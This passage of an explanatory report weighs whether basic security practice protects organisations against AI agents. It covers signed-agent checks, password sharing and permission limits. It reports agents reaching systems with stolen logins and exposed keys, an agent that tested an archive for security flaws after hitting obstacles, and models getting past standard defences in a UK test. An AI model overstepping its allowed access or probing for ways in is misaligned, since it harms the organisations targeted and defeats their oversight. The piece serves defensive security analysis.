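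A website that accepts only signed agents from well-known companies will turn away customers who use a small developer's agent or run their own. Some of those customers may rely on an agent because a disability makes the website hard to use. The website may do better to accept unidentified agents for reading prices or placing small orders, and cap what they can do. It has a stronger case for requiring identification before changing an address or sending money.

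NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. At the refund desk, clerks will be tempted to let the assistant use their logins again if its own login is slow or keeps expiring in the middle of a task.

### How far basic security goes

Some security researchers think that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the incidents so far. In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, Sabin (2026) reports for Axios that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security company Corridor who helped investigate other recent incidents, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". The agents used stolen logins and exposed keys, as human intruders have done for decades. Sabin concludes that old advice such as closing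 exposed services, replacing leaked credentials, installing patches and limiting access still applies.

The computing professor Vishal Misra makes a similar point about the companies running the agents, saying that the security of the test environments the agents left was "extremely lax" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

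This argument is right about the order of work. A company whose password is on a public web page should change the password before buying software to interpret agents' plans. Removing permissions and setting them to expire are also old advice, and in its August post NIST treats established practice as the foundation for new standards.

Basic security is much less effective against a delegated agent acting within its permissions. Even with every patch installed and every password secret, the refund desk's assistant could still have refunded $4.7 million. A strict reading of "limit access" might cover this, but only if it includes how much someone may do as well as what they may open. Many access systems record only what someone may open.

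Agents may also use old methods on targets that few people would have bothered to attack. Sabin describes an agent that was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and, when it met obstacles, tested for security flaws as another way in. Herley's economics suggests that a profit-seeking criminal would have left such records alone, but the agent was only trying to finish its task. This strengthens the case for basic security, because an archive can no longer assume it is safe just because it has nothing worth stealing. It also undermines Sabin's conclusion that companies' defences needn't change, since many organisations had reasonably chosen to do without some of those defences.

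The incidents investigators have found may also be simpler than the ones they missed, because crude intrusions tend to leave clearer traces. In the UK's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's newest models got past many standard defences, though under favourable conditions. Cable's description fits the cases he examined but is weak evidence about what stronger models will do.

Basic measures, such as replacing leaked keys, also depend on people carrying them out in time. A company that looks for leaked keys once a quarter may leave one usable for three months.
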